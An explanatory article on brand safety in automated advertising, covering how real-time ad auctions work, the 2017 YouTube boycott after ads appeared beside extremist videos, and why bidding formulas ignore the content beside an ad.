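# Brand safety crises in automated advertising since the 2017 YouTube boycott

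## How automated buying places an advertisement

Programmatic advertising is the buying and placing of ads by software, usually through an auction that runs while a web page or video loads. About 90% of spending on digital display advertising is now programmatic, according to the trade publication PPC Land, though some of those deals have fixed prices and involve no auction. Advertisers seldom choose the particular page, app or video in which an ad appears (its placement), and ads occasionally appear beside terrorist propaganda or pornography. Brand safety is the industry's term for keeping ads away from content that no mainstream advertiser wants to fund. *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the term took hold in 2017, when press reports about ads on extremist YouTube videos led more than 250 advertisers to suspend their spending.

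In February 2017, The Times (2017) found an ad for the new Mercedes E-Class saloon a few seconds into a YouTube video titled *Beautiful Nasheed*, in which a song praised jihad over a picture of the Isis flag. The video had more than 115,000 views by then, according to The Drum's *Mercedes-Benz asks agencies to 'review' safe media lists* (2017). When the newspaper told Mercedes, which had not expected its ad to appear there, the company asked its media agencies to "review and if necessary update" their lists of blocked terms.

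On the open web, a different company often handles each step in placing such an ad, which makes the process easier to follow than on YouTube.

### The auction on the open web

Suppose someone opens an article on a small news site. The site's owner, the publisher, has reserved a space on the page for an ad and has an account with a supply-side platform, software that offers such spaces for sale. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) describes the auction that follows. The supply-side platform offers one impression (one showing of one ad to one person) at an ad exchange, a marketplace that gathers offers from many such platforms. The exchange then invites bids from demand-side platforms (DSPs), software that bids on advertisers' behalf.

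The invitation to bid is a short structured message called a bid request. It identifies the impression, can set a minimum price and a deadline, and usually describes the site, the device and the user. Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* lists what bidders on its exchange receive, including the page's address (for some sites), the user's location and IP address, and an encrypted cookie ID that lets a bidder recognise the same browser across sites.

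Each DSP then works out what the impression is worth to its advertisers, which depends largely on who is viewing the page. A car maker will pay more to reach someone who has been visiting car sites. In an example from The Times, a person who looks at the Mercedes website in February may therefore see a Mercedes ad on a hate site in April. Two people who open the same page can also see different ads, so a brand manager who visits the hate site might not see the brand's ad there.

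The DSP replies with an ad and a bid, expressed as a price per thousand impressions (CPM) although only one impression is on sale. PPC Land reports that Google's exchange waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for replies and discards any that arrive later. The highest bidder's ad appears in the ad space. In 2017 the winner typically paid the runner-up's bid plus about a cent, but between 2018 and 2019 the display exchanges switched to charging winners their full bid. With top bids of £6 and £5, the switch raises the cost of one impression from about 0.5p to 0.6p.

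Nobody looks at the page at any point in this sequence. PubMatic, a single supply-side platform, processes about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day.

The DSP often receives the page's address, although David Carroll, who taught media design at The New School in New York, gave a fair description of the result when he told The Times that "ads don't know where they appear". In the ad exchange TripleLift's guide to its bid requests, the *Site Object* has fields for the URL and content categories, and the *Content Object* adds genre, keywords and a rating such as a film certificate. Rijo points out that no standard field carries a safety score, though the same standard does have fields in which a seller can list the advertisers it refuses. A bidder learns little about a page's contents from the URL alone unless a person or program has already examined the page.

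The information about the seller can also be wrong. After the auction, payment goes to whoever holds the seller ID in the bid request. Vekaria and colleagues found unrelated sites sharing these IDs, a practice called dark pooling. A site whose quality is too low for an exchange to accept can use an accepted site's account in return for a share of the revenue, and still pass the DSP's basic seller checks. The researchers confirmed that misinformation sites were using 297 pools across 38 exchanges.

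### YouTube's version

The chain is shorter on YouTube because Google owns the site, runs the auction and supplies the bidding software. Before the 2017 reports, Google had decided to stop selling YouTube ads through its open exchange. AdExchanger's *Google To Yank YouTube Inventory Out Of AdX By Year's End* put the affected share at a reported 5% of YouTube buying. The decision left advertisers with Google's own tools, AdWords and DoubleClick Bid Manager.

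Google also has a large presence on both sides of the open-web auction. In April 2025, US federal judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the servers that publishers use to manage their ad space. The remedies she ordered in September 2026 restrict Google's conduct but let it keep both businesses (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*).

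When a viewer opens a YouTube video, Google's system picks an ad. Google tells video makers in *How ads show on videos you monetize* that the system chooses automatically, based on context such as the video's metadata and on whether the content is "advertiser-friendly", and that Google does not manually control every ad. However, a few large partners sell ads on their own videos directly and take full responsibility for where those ads run.

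Google then shares the revenue with the video's maker. In 2017 The Times reported that ads generally paid $5 to $8 per thousand views or clicks, and that the person who posted the video received 55%. The share on ordinary videos is still 55%, according to Google, while makers of Shorts, YouTube's short videos, receive 45% of the money allocated to them from a common pool. If every one of 115,000 views of *Beautiful Nasheed* had carried an ad at the rates The Times reported, the ads would have brought in roughly $575 to $920, of which the poster would have received about $320 to $510. The real figure was probably lower, since many views carry no ad, and The Times did not establish what this poster earned.

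### What the advertiser sets

An advertiser on YouTube sets a budget, an audience, and a price or a result to aim for, such as sales or sign-ups. Google's *About targeting for Video campaigns* lists ways to select an audience, including age, household income, interests, recent events such as a marriage or a house move, and past visits to the advertiser's own website. The advertiser may also restrict the content by topic or keyword, or by naming individual placements. Google's *About placement targeting* gives the example of a travel company that chooses a page about travel. Unless the advertiser names placements, the software chooses them.

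Automated buying gives advertisers goal-level control, meaning that they set the aim and budget while the system makes the individual choices. An advertiser who buys half a page in a newspaper, the older method, knows the title and roughly what it prints. In 2017, large advertisers were often further removed from the choices because an agency set up their campaigns. The Times found that agency contracts often denied clients the right to audit what the agency made on a deal.

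Google has moved some of its products further towards goal-level control since 2017. In early 2023 it removed content targeting from video campaigns that aim only at conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser wants), so advertisers can no longer target topics or placements in those campaigns. Performance Max goes further. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* calls it a "goal-based campaign type", and it covers YouTube, Search, Gmail, Maps and sites across the web in one purchase. According to PPC Land, the advertiser supplies a budget, a conversion goal, some text and images, and hints about likely customers, and Google's systems determine where to bid, how much to bid, and which version of the ad to assemble.

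### The buying problem as a formula

Engineers who build bidding software state the problem compactly. In Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, it has this form, with the price written here as p:

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i \le B$$

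The software looks for the set of impressions with the greatest total value that the advertiser's budget, B, will cover. Over some period, typically a day, N impressions come up for sale. For each impression i, p_i is the price and v_i is the value to the advertiser, usually an estimate of how likely the impression is to produce a click or a sale. The variable x_i equals 1 if the advertiser wins the impression and 0 if it does not.

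If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid v_i/λ, where λ (lambda) is one number for the whole campaign. This bid wins when the price p_i is below v_i/λ, or equivalently when v_i/p_i is above λ. The software therefore buys every impression that offers more than λ in value per pound. For example, an impression with a 0.1% chance of producing a £10 sale is worth 1p, so with λ at 2 the software bids 0.5p, a CPM of £5. Too high a λ leaves money unspent, and too low a λ exhausts the budget early. In *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), the right value spends the last of the budget just as the impressions run out.

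The formula does not include the content beside the ad. Content can affect v_i indirectly, if people on some kinds of page click more often, but then the software is responding to the clicks. An Isis video and a cookery video whose viewers are equally likely to buy a car have the same v_i. To keep the ad off the Isis video, somebody has to remove that impression from the list before the bidding, for instance with an exclusion list (sites, channels or words beside which the ads may not run) or a filter based on page ratings.

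Wu and colleagues' system shows that the bidding step needs little information about content. Their program adjusts λ about every 15 minutes, using seven statistics: the time, the budget left, the number of adjustments left, the rate of spending, the average CPM, the share of auctions won, and the value won in the last interval. In training, rewarding the program for the value won in each interval taught it to bid high from the start and run out of money. They fixed this by rewarding each action based on the highest whole-day total it had ever been part of. The engineers could see the effect of running out of money in the day's total, but placing a car ad on an Isis video does not change that total.

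*DRIVE*, a 2026 paper on automated bidding, keeps the formula's objective and budget and adds limits on measures such as the cost per customer action or the return on investment. Its statement of the problem still has no term for content.

### Two million impressions

At £5 per thousand impressions, a £10,000 campaign buys 2,000,000 impressions. Suppose 99.9% of them appear beside harmless content. The other 2,000 appear beside unsafe content, and anyone who sees one can photograph it. The error rate would have to be below one in two million for the expected number of unsafe impressions to fall below one.

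Checking every impression by hand is impractical because it would cost more than six times as much as the campaign itself. At ten seconds per impression, the work would take one person about 5,600 hours, which at £12 an hour comes to some £67,000. An advertiser could avoid most of this checking by approving a short list of sites in advance, but it would then not reach customers on any other site.

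How many of the 2,000,000 count as bad also depends on who is judging. Rijo describes brand safety as a minimum standard under which terrorist propaganda, child exploitation, graphic violence and the sale of illegal drugs are unfit for every advertiser. Brand suitability goes beyond that minimum and is each advertiser's choice about lawful but sensitive content. An airline may want to avoid a news report about a plane crash that a supermarket would be willing to appear beside. The report is good journalism, and a system that treats it as unsafe for everyone needlessly costs the newspaper money.

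The 2,000 unsafe impressions can harm the advertiser's reputation and send money to whoever made the content, and either can happen without the other. A single photograph may be enough to harm the advertiser's reputation. In the example, the unsafe impressions cost £10 in all, of which £5.50 would go to the makers on YouTube's standard terms. This is a trivial sum unless thousands of campaigns contribute.

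An ad can put an advertiser's name at risk without earning the maker of the video anything. The Times found ads for Argos, a retailer, and Marie Curie, a hospice charity, on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group, but the payment went to the copyright holder of the white-nationalist song on the soundtrack. PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies ad policy for non monetized Partner Program videos* notes that YouTube also runs ads on some channels outside its revenue-sharing programme, and those channels get no share. The reverse case, in which a publisher earns money without visible harm to the advertiser's name, attracts less attention because there is no picture of the ad beside the content. Vekaria and colleagues found ads from 55 reputable brands, including Nike, Microsoft and Samsung, on misinformation sites, and when they contacted the brands, the replies indicated that most had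 been unaware of it.

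## The 2017 YouTube boycott

The Mercedes ad on *Beautiful Nasheed* was one of many examples in the investigation that The Times published on 9 February 2017. Reporters opened extremist videos and websites and noted which ads appeared. On YouTube they found a Nissan dealer's ads on the official pages of British far-right groups, and an ad for Sony on an antisemitic video. On the open web, Waitrose and the V&A museum had ads on the site of Britain First, a far-right party, while ads for Disney, Dropbox and John Lewis ran on a site hosting lectures by a man serving life for terrorism. The newspaper put the number of affected Western brands in the hundreds, but did not report how common such placements were.

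Anyone could post a video on YouTube, but earning money from ads required Google's approval, which took a few days to a few weeks. Supporters of extremist groups appeared to have obtained this approval. When the reporters showed Google the videos, it took some down and promised to review the rest. Google also said that advertisers could choose to avoid content they considered inappropriate.

Few advertisers left at this stage. Jaguar Land Rover suspended all its digital advertising in the UK, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Jaguar Land Rover Suspends UK Digital Ads After Terror Funding Allegations* (2017), and The Baron's *Thomson Reuters halts digital ads after 'funding terrorism' report* (2017) described a partial suspension by Thomson Reuters. Similar findings two years earlier had not led to a boycott. A newspaper had found ads for Asda, Nissan and other brands on sites devoted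 to paedophilia, incest and bestiality. Royal Ascot's ad ran on a forum about sex with animals, apparently because the word "horse" appeared there so often. The brands removed their ads from those sites but kept buying ad space the same way.

### Parliament and the March follow-up

On 14 March, MPs questioned Peter Barron, Google's head of communications for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, as part of an inquiry into hate crime. According to the Home Affairs Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2017), Barron said YouTube worked by "notice and takedown". Google relied on users to flag videos, received about 200,000 flags a day, and reviewed 98% of them within 24 hours. The committee's chair, Yvette Cooper, asked why a video of National Action, a banned neo-Nazi group, had stayed up until the committee complained. Barron replied that Google had acted within a couple of hours of the complaint.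 Cooper then asked whether Google should at least check for banned organisations itself, and Barron pointed to the 400 hours of video uploaded every minute.

Another member, Chuka Umunna, asked whether supporters of Isis and neo-Nazi groups had made money from YouTube ads. Barron first objected that the uploader of the video on The Times's front page had earned nothing, because the money went to the music's owner, and that the sums were very small. Pressed again, he conceded, "I don't dispute that, on occasions, of course that will happen."

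Barron also said that some of the newspaper's examples broke Google's advertising rules but not its looser rules on what could stay on the site. Google had therefore already decided that such videos should carry no ads, but its system had put ads on them anyway.

The Times published its second investigation that week, this time focusing on public money. City AM's *Government pulls YouTube ads after investigation into taxpayers funding extremism* lists some of the placements: a Metropolitan Police ad on a website linked to Hezbollah, an ad for a Royal Air Force charity beside content from a Polish far-right organisation, and a BBC ad on the YouTube page of Wagdi Ghoneim, a preacher banned from the UK for glorifying terrorism. According to Ponsford's *Government and Guardian suspend Youtube ads after Times revelations over extremist material*, the reporters also found the Guardian's membership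 offer on a Britain First video.

The Guardian announced on 16 March that it was withdrawing its advertising from Google and YouTube. The next day, the government suspended its YouTube ads and summoned Google's executives to the Cabinet Office. A spokesman for the prime minister said ministers wanted reassurance that Google had the technical expertise to keep government ads out of the wrong places, according to Reuters' *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017).

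Transport for London, the Financial Conduct Authority, Channel 4 and L'Oréal withdrew too. *UK government, advertisers pull YouTube ads* (Degun, 2017) gives the last two advertisers' reasons. Channel 4's marketing chief, Dan Brooke, said the placements broke assurances that YouTube had given the channel's media agency. L'Oréal said Google appeared to have put some of the videos in the wrong category before selling the space. Neither company had ignored the risk, but both had relied on what the seller told them about videos they could not realistically check themselves.

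### Google apologises

Google's UK managing director, Ronan Harris, responded first, on 17 March. *UK Government pulls all its ads from YouTube* (Chapman, 2017) reports his statement that in 2016 Google removed nearly 2 billion ads, banned more than 100,000 publishers and kept ads off more than 300 million YouTube videos. Harris said that ads appeared against content that broke Google's policies in "a very small percentage of cases", but he did not say how many.

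Matt Brittin, Google's head in Europe, apologised on 20 March at an advertising conference in London. Reuters' *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017) quotes him apologising to advertisers "who might have been affected". He accepted responsibility but added that agencies and brands did not always make full use of the controls Google offered, according to The Register's *Google's stock rating downgraded as YouTube ad boycott contagion goes global*.

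By then the boycott had spread well beyond the first few companies. *Global brands shun Google* (Mostrous, 2017), published in The Times the next day, put the total at more than 250 companies and named 18 advertisers that had pulled out, including Tesco, HSBC, McDonald's and Volkswagen. This count predates the American withdrawals, and other outlets' figures differed slightly, with The Register reporting more than 200 at about the same time. A single decision could also add many companies to the count, as when the UK branch of the advertising group Havas withdrew all its clients' ads.

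Brittin also told the conference that Google did not plan to employ anyone to search for extremist videos. Staff would look at a video only after a user or Google's software had flagged it. Mostrous reported that The Times had flagged six virulently antisemitic videos as a test the previous week, and that Google removed none of them within 24 hours. It took down four after the newspaper contacted it again.

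This is technically consistent with the 98% figure, which counted videos reviewed, not videos removed (Barron used both words before the committee). But all six are unlikely to have been among the 2% reviewed more slowly. More probably, reviewers looked at most of them and left them up, and YouTube reversed at least some of those decisions when it looked again under pressure from a newspaper.

On 21 March, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, published a longer apology, *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (Schindler, 2017). He promised to remove ads from more hateful and derogatory content, to run ads only with content from legitimate members of YouTube's revenue-sharing programme, and to change the default settings so that campaigns avoided "potentially objectionable" content unless the advertiser chose otherwise. Advertisers would be able to exclude a site or channel from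 all their campaigns at once. Google would hire "significant numbers of people" and build new machine-learning tools to review questionable content, and it would resolve complaints about misplaced ads within hours. Most of these changes concerned which videos could carry ads. Schindler said only that the company was taking "a hard look" at its rules on what could stay on YouTube at all.

### Four hundred hours a minute

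Schindler, Barron and Harris's colleagues all cited the rate of uploads, which is a serious obstacle to checking everything by hand. Four hundred hours of video a minute comes to 576,000 hours a day. Watching all of it once at normal speed would take 72,000 people, each working an eight-hour shift. Google's parent company had 73,992 employees at the end of that month, according to Alphabet (2017).

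The figure was a weaker answer to advertisers than it sounded, though, because it measured the work of inspecting everything people posted, when advertisers needed only the videos that carried their ads to be inspected. Google did not have to put an ad on a video as soon as it was uploaded. Degun reports that ISBA, the trade body for Britain's biggest advertisers, demanded that Google stop selling any space it could not guarantee as safe and reconsider running ads on new uploads before it had classified them.

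Most new videos are harmless, and many get a large share of their views early, so delaying ads on them would have cost Google and the videos' makers some revenue. An unnamed marketer described Google's existing choice as "monetise first, moderate later".

### American advertisers join

Schindler's promises did not stop the withdrawals. On 22 March, the day after his post, AT&T, Verizon, Johnson & Johnson and the car rental company Enterprise said they were suspending ads. *AT&T and Johnson & Johnson pull ads from YouTube*, by Maheshwari and Wakabayashi, quotes AT&T's condition for coming back: "Until Google can ensure this won't happen again, we are removing our ads". Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research Group, told them that brands wanted to hear there was zero risk, and that a promise to try harder was not enough.

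AT&T asked for a guarantee of zero risk, which no automated system could offer across millions of impressions. But Google was offering only to lower the rate at which ads appeared beside objectionable content.

PepsiCo, Starbucks and the satellite broadcaster Dish followed within days. Many of the suspensions were partial. AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and Verizon kept their search ads, which appear beside Google's search results and so carried no comparable risk. MarTech's *Timeline* records that General Motors kept advertising on YouTube's home page, and that Walmart and Johnson & Johnson said they would keep buying ads on "YouTube Preferred" channels, which Google sold as a package. These companies stopped buying YouTube ads that software matched to videos from an enormous pool, but kept buying placements where they knew roughly what would appear alongside their ads.

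### Who found the ads

The advertisers, their agencies and Google all learned of the placements from the newspaper, whose reporters had discovered them, although each had more data than the reporters and more money at stake. The charity Marie Curie said it was "absolutely not" aware of its ad on the Combat 18 video, and L'Oréal said the same of its ads.

Part of the explanation is that many advertisers had no list of the videos their ads had run on. Schindler promised to extend video-level reports to all advertisers "in the coming months", which implies that some could not get them in March. Without a report, an advertiser could learn where an ad had appeared only by chance or from someone else.

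Agencies were better placed to ask, but an agency that earns more as ad volume rises has little to gain from investigating what it buys. The Times reported that a US investigation in 2016 had found some agencies steering clients towards digital advertising for their own benefit, in some cases by reselling ad space at a large mark-up that the client could not see. Hicham Felter of ISBA said there was a suspicion that agency profits, rather than better results, were driving the growth of programmatic buying. The large agencies that responded denied any wrongdoing, and the accusation does not show that any agency knew about a particular extremist video.

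Google depended heavily on flags, but its flagging system was for reporting videos that broke the rules, not ads that appeared in the wrong place. Most people who saw the Mercedes ad on a jihadist song had chosen to play the song, and few of them were likely to complain. Google also received reports from specialists, including a British police unit whose flags Barron described as about 80% accurate, but that unit was looking for terrorist material rather than misplaced ads.

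Any journalist with a reason to look could find these ad placements using a web browser. Activists had already used the same approach on the open web, where a group called Sleeping Giants publicly told companies that their ads were running on Breitbart, an American right-wing news site. More than 1,200 companies had pulled their ads from Breitbart in the months before the boycott, according to Chapman, and many had not known that their ads were there. Outsiders can embarrass a company with one screenshot, but they see only the ads that the auction shows them, so they cannot tell an advertiser how many other placements there are or confirm that the problem has gone away.

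### What the boycott cost Google

On the day of Brittin's apology, Pivotal downgraded Alphabet's shares from "Buy" to "Hold". Wieser's reason, quoted in The Register, was that Google was "attempting to minimize the problem rather than eliminating it". The shares fell about 4% in the following days, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2017).

The most widely repeated estimate of the damage, $750 million, came from analysts at the investment bank Nomura Instinet. According to Tech Monitor, they based it on five boycotting companies (AT&T, Verizon, Walmart, General Motors and Johnson & Johnson) that were among the top 20 US advertisers and together accounted for 7.5% of the US advertising market. The analysts expected YouTube to take $10.2 billion in gross revenue that year, and 7.5% of that is about $765 million.

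The estimate looks too high as a central forecast, since it assumes the loss of all that spending for a year. Walmart, General Motors and Johnson & Johnson had not left completely. Also, when one bidder leaves an auction, the seller can still sell the impression to another, so it loses only the difference in price. Suppose three advertisers bid £6, £5 and £4.80 per thousand impressions, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. If the highest bidder joins a boycott, the price falls from £5 to £4.80, a loss of 4%. The loss grows if many bidders leave together, as some did in March 2017, but thousands of smaller advertisers were still bidding.

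Analysts at RBC Capital Markets expected the backlash to reduce Alphabet's net revenue for the year by 2%. This is a larger sum than Nomura's estimate, although it sounds milder and the Smith School presented it that way. Alphabet's first-quarter revenue, after payments to partners for traffic, was about $20.2 billion, so 2% of a year's revenue at that rate would be roughly $1.6 billion.

Alphabet's results show no loss on this scale. Its revenue for the first quarter of 2017 was $24.8 billion, up 22% on the year before. In Britain, where the boycott began, revenue rose 16% after adjusting for the weak pound. The chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, said that YouTube's revenue was still growing "at a significant rate", and the shares rose by more than 4% in after-hours trading, according to DW. The first quarter is a poor test, however, because only its last 16 days fell after the Guardian's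 withdrawal. Tubefilter's *Google Addresses YouTube Ad Controversy In Q1 2017 Earnings Report* (2017) noted that a dip could still appear in the second quarter.

Alphabet first disclosed YouTube's advertising revenue in early 2020, reporting $8.15 billion for 2017, $11.16 billion for 2018 and $15.15 billion for 2019. The increase from 2017 to 2018, about $3 billion, was four times Nomura's estimate of the boycott's damage. The figures do not include 2016, so they cannot show how fast YouTube grew in the year of the boycott, or how much faster it would have grown without one. Revenue in 2017 was $2 billion below Nomura's forecast of $10.2 billion, but Nomura had to guess because Google kept YouTube's revenue secret, so most of the gap is more likely due to forecasting error than to the boycott. The figures rule out a lasting withdrawal by advertisers, but not a loss of a few hundred million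 dollars.

The boycott had no common end date because each advertiser set its own terms. AT&T wanted Google to ensure that the placements would not recur, and the Guardian told Reuters that it would stay away until it received similar guarantees. The British government asked for reassurance about Google's technical expertise, which was easier for Google to provide.

### The charge of opportunism

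Some people in the industry privately doubted that the boycott was only about extremist videos. B&T's *Is The YouTube Boycott Merely A Case Of Good Old Fashioned Google Bashing?* summarises interviews with more than a dozen advertising executives at the London conference, who suggested that the boycott looked opportunistic. Some thought that advertisers and agencies hoped to use Google's discomfort as leverage in negotiations.

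The sceptics had a reasonable case. Advertisers could hardly have been surprised, because trade journalists had been writing about YouTube's risks for years. Digiday's *Opportunism knocks* traces the problem back to 2011 and calls advertising there "a bit of a dice roll". The boycott also came at a convenient time, just before the annual events where broadcasters and online video companies sell advertising for the months ahead. In Digiday's *The YouTube ad boycott concisely explained*, a newspaper executive said media owners were "punishing Google to grab spend", and British broadcasters were already selling more ads on their video-on-demand services.

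Several of the loudest critics, including The Guardian, Channel 4, ITV and The Times, competed with Google for advertising. The Times's February investigation quoted a television executive who complained that money flowing online left newspapers unable to fund journalism. Wieser, no defender of Google, warned that the company faced "a hostile industry of media owners" in Europe that would be happy to publicise further failures.

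The 250 withdrawals are weak evidence of how large or small the problem was, because a company may leave out of horror, because its rivals have left, or because it wants a discount. The placements were real whatever the motives of the people who publicised them. Barron admitted to Parliament that they had happened, and Google took down videos that the reporters had found. It arguably helped that a competitor had a motive to look, since nobody inside the buying chain had looked hard enough.

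### How few is very few

In early April, Schindler defended Google by telling the technology site Recode that "it has always been a small problem", affecting "very very very small numbers" of ads. He also told The New York Times that the company had been in "emergency mode". Business Insider noticed the tension between the two statements. Both could be sincere, since a rare failure can still be an emergency if it drives away the largest customers.

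Even at this low rate, extremists could still have received a meaningful sum. Estimates of that sum varied widely and had little evidence behind them. Campaign Asia's *Brands accused of funding terror groups through online ads* put the likely total at tens of thousands of pounds, while Cluley (2017), in *Google's YouTube battle with big brands*, mentions suggestions of more than £250,000. Barron thought the amounts from the videos in question were tiny, and City AM noted that the March investigation had not established a total.

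The highest of these figures, £250,000, would require about 41 million views at the rate City AM reports, £6.14 per thousand ad views. People watched more than a billion hours of YouTube a day at the time, or about 6 billion views a day if the average view lasted ten minutes. Over a year, the 41 million views would be about one in 54,000. Schindler could therefore be right to call that a very small number, even though £250,000 would be a great deal of money to a group like Combat 18.

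Google could easily have given up the revenue from extremist videos, but it did not know which videos those were. A fail-safe would have kept ads off every video that Google had not yet checked, and nearly all of the lost revenue would have come from harmless ones. The chief operating officer of a major brand understated this cost in Digiday's *'Indefensible': Ad execs light up Google over brand safety*, saying there was "absolutely no reason for them not to have a fail-safe". The executive reasoned that if misplaced ads brought in only a fraction of Google's revenue, as Google argued, the company could easily do without them.

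## Why campaign goals did not keep ads off extremist and false content

Google, its critics and later researchers have given different reasons for placements like those of 2017. Four explanations cover most of the ground:

- Campaign goals left out content, so the bidding software had no reason to avoid a jihadist video.
- Advertisers and platforms did set limits on content, but the system misjudged what a page or video contained.
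- Agencies, exchanges and platforms earned more from selling many impressions than from checking them.
- Advertisers had controls that would have worked, but did not use them or check the results.

More than one explanation can apply to the same ad. Mercedes already had lists of blocked terms when its ad ran on *Beautiful Nasheed*, and Google's rules already barred ads from some of the videos that The Times found. So even in 2017, the gap in the campaign goal was not the only fault. Identifying the right explanation matters because the remedies differ. For example, a better content rating does not help an advertiser who never switched the filter on.

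### Adding content to the formula

An advertiser who cares about content can add a ban to the bidding formula described earlier:

$$x_i = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } U$$

U is the set of impressions beside content that the advertiser considers unsafe. Under a ban such as an exclusion list, the software skips these impressions and spends the money elsewhere.

The alternative is a penalty, which subtracts the expected harm from the value of each impression:

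$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{N} (v_i - q_i H)\, x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i \le B$$

The best bid changes from v_i/λ to (v_i − q_i H)/λ, where q_i is the probability that the content is unsafe and H is the cost to the advertiser of one impression beside unsafe content.

The earlier impression was worth 1p, and the software bid 0.5p for it with λ at 2. If the only information available to the software is that one impression in a thousand is unsafe, an H of £1 makes the expected harm 0.1p and lowers the bid only to 0.45p. H would have to reach £10 to stop the bid, and it would then stop the same bid on every other unchecked page too. But if the software identifies the page as unsafe, an H of 1p is enough. An exact price for harm therefore achieves little unless the software can identify unsafe pages, in which case a rough price would do.

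An advertiser could also cap the harm. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) gives a version of the formula with several limits besides the budget. The advertiser chooses each limit, and each has its own multiplier in the bid. The paper's example is a limit on the cost per customer action, but the same mathematics would allow a limit of, say, 200 expected unsafe impressions per campaign. The multiplier on that limit would then replace H. The advertiser would no longer have to set a price, but someone would still have to choose the limit and estimate q_i for every page.

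### Listing U and pricing H

Nobody can list U completely in advance. Auctions close too quickly for anyone to rate a page during the bidding, so companies rate pages beforehand, and as Rijo notes, a page they have never crawled has no rating. New pages and videos appear all the time, and a news site's home page can switch from covering sport to covering a massacre without changing its address. Google's DSP offers an option to refuse unrated pages, but this treats them all as unsafe and so also excludes many harmless pages, particularly new ones.

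Advertisers differ in which pages they consider unsuitable. An airline, for example, avoids reports of plane crashes. Even a complete list of unsuitable pages would not keep an ad off one of them if the seller gave a false address for the page.

Pricing H is no easier, because advertisers have no reliable figure for either the cost of bad publicity or the chance that an impression will lead to it. Suppose a published photograph of an ad beside an Isis video would cost the advertiser £100,000. If one in ten million such impressions leads to a published photograph, the expected harm is 1p per impression, exactly enough to stop the bid in the example. If one in a hundred million does, the expected harm is 0.1p and the software still bids 0.45p on a page it has classed as unsafe. Ahmad, Sen, Eesley and Brynjolfsson reported in *Nature* in 2024 that companies fund misinformation despite a consumer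 backlash, but advertisers cannot readily convert a backlash into pence per impression.

Ad money that reaches an extremist group also harms other people. An advertiser that counts only its own losses leaves that harm out of H, so its H is too low from those people's point of view.

### Bids that follow people

Because the software's goal has no term for content, it tends to favour whichever pages are cheaper. Suppose a likely car buyer reads a newspaper site in the morning and a hate site in the evening. The car maker's software values the impression equally on both sites and bids £5 per thousand on each. Other advertisers have pushed the price of the newspaper's space up to £6, while the hate site's space sells for £1, so the car maker loses the newspaper auction and wins the one on the hate site. Advertisers that exclude the hate site can make this worse for the rest, because the price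 falls further when there are fewer bidders.

Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Before & After*, examined which ads reach particular kinds of people on misinformation sites. They simulated six users, a man and a woman in each of the Netherlands, Greece and the United States, and gave each a browsing history from which advertisers could infer the user's gender and interests. A seventh profile had no history. A crawler then opened the home page and a random inner page of each misinformation site and clicked on the ads to identify the advertisers.

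The researchers found 2,480 advertisers, including 23 Fortune 500 companies, on 392 sites. The Greek man saw ads for the online retailer Temu on 86 of the sites. The American woman saw ads for JJ's House, which sells wedding dresses, on 80, and the American man saw ads for a glasses shop on 59. Papadogiannakis and colleagues think the ad networks most likely judged that these ads would interest the user, and do not suggest that the advertisers chose the sites.

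That reading fits how bidding works, and few retailers would pick 86 misinformation sites by hand. But the counts do not prove it, since a retailer that bid a little on every user would also appear on dozens of sites. Ads can also appear when there is no browsing history to target. Vekaria and colleagues set their crawler to open each page with a new browser profile, and ads from well-known brands still appeared.

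### Sites built to hold ads

Made-for-advertising sites attract visitors with sensational clickbait, then show them as many ads as possible, often with pop-ups and autoplay videos. Most are not extremist, and their articles need not be false, but they make money from the same gap in campaign goals.

Many buyers judge a campaign by the price of its impressions and by viewability, the share of ads that appeared on a screen. A site owner can improve both without improving the content. Extra ad spaces on each page create more impressions to sell, and an ad that stays in view while the visitor scrolls scores well on viewability. A bidder seeking cheap, viewable impressions will then find plenty on such sites.

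The *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), from the US trade body the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), examined 35.5 billion impressions that 21 advertisers bought on the open web for $123 million between September 2022 and January 2023. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites. The study compared part of the data with a list of 4,500 known made-for-advertising sites and found that these sites accounted for 21% of impressions and 15% of spending, so an impression on them cost about a third less than one elsewhere. They also took 14% of spending in private deals, in which advertisers pay for more selective access.

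Made-for-advertising sites now take a much smaller share of spending. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) put the figure at 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.4–0.6% during 2025. Comparing this with the 2023 study's 15% overstates the fall, because that study covered only the open web, while the benchmark also includes television delivered over the internet, which took 47.5% of spending that quarter. If all the made-for-advertising money went to the web, which took 42.3%, it came to about 2.6% of web spending. The 66 advertisers in the benchmark also volunteered to have their buying measured, so they are probably more careful than most.

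Even so, a fall from 15% to roughly 2.6% is large, and it didn't require a new kind of bidding formula. Once the ANA published the figures, buyers and exchanges had a reason to look for these sites, and lists of them already existed. This supports the explanation that buyers had usable controls and neglected them, at least for this kind of site.

By the ANA's broader measure, 36% of spending in 2023 went, after fees, to impressions that were viewable, measurable, free of detected fraud and not on made-for-advertising sites. The latest edition, Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), puts the figure at a record 45.1% for the second quarter of 2026. An impression can meet all four requirements even if it appears beside false or hateful content.

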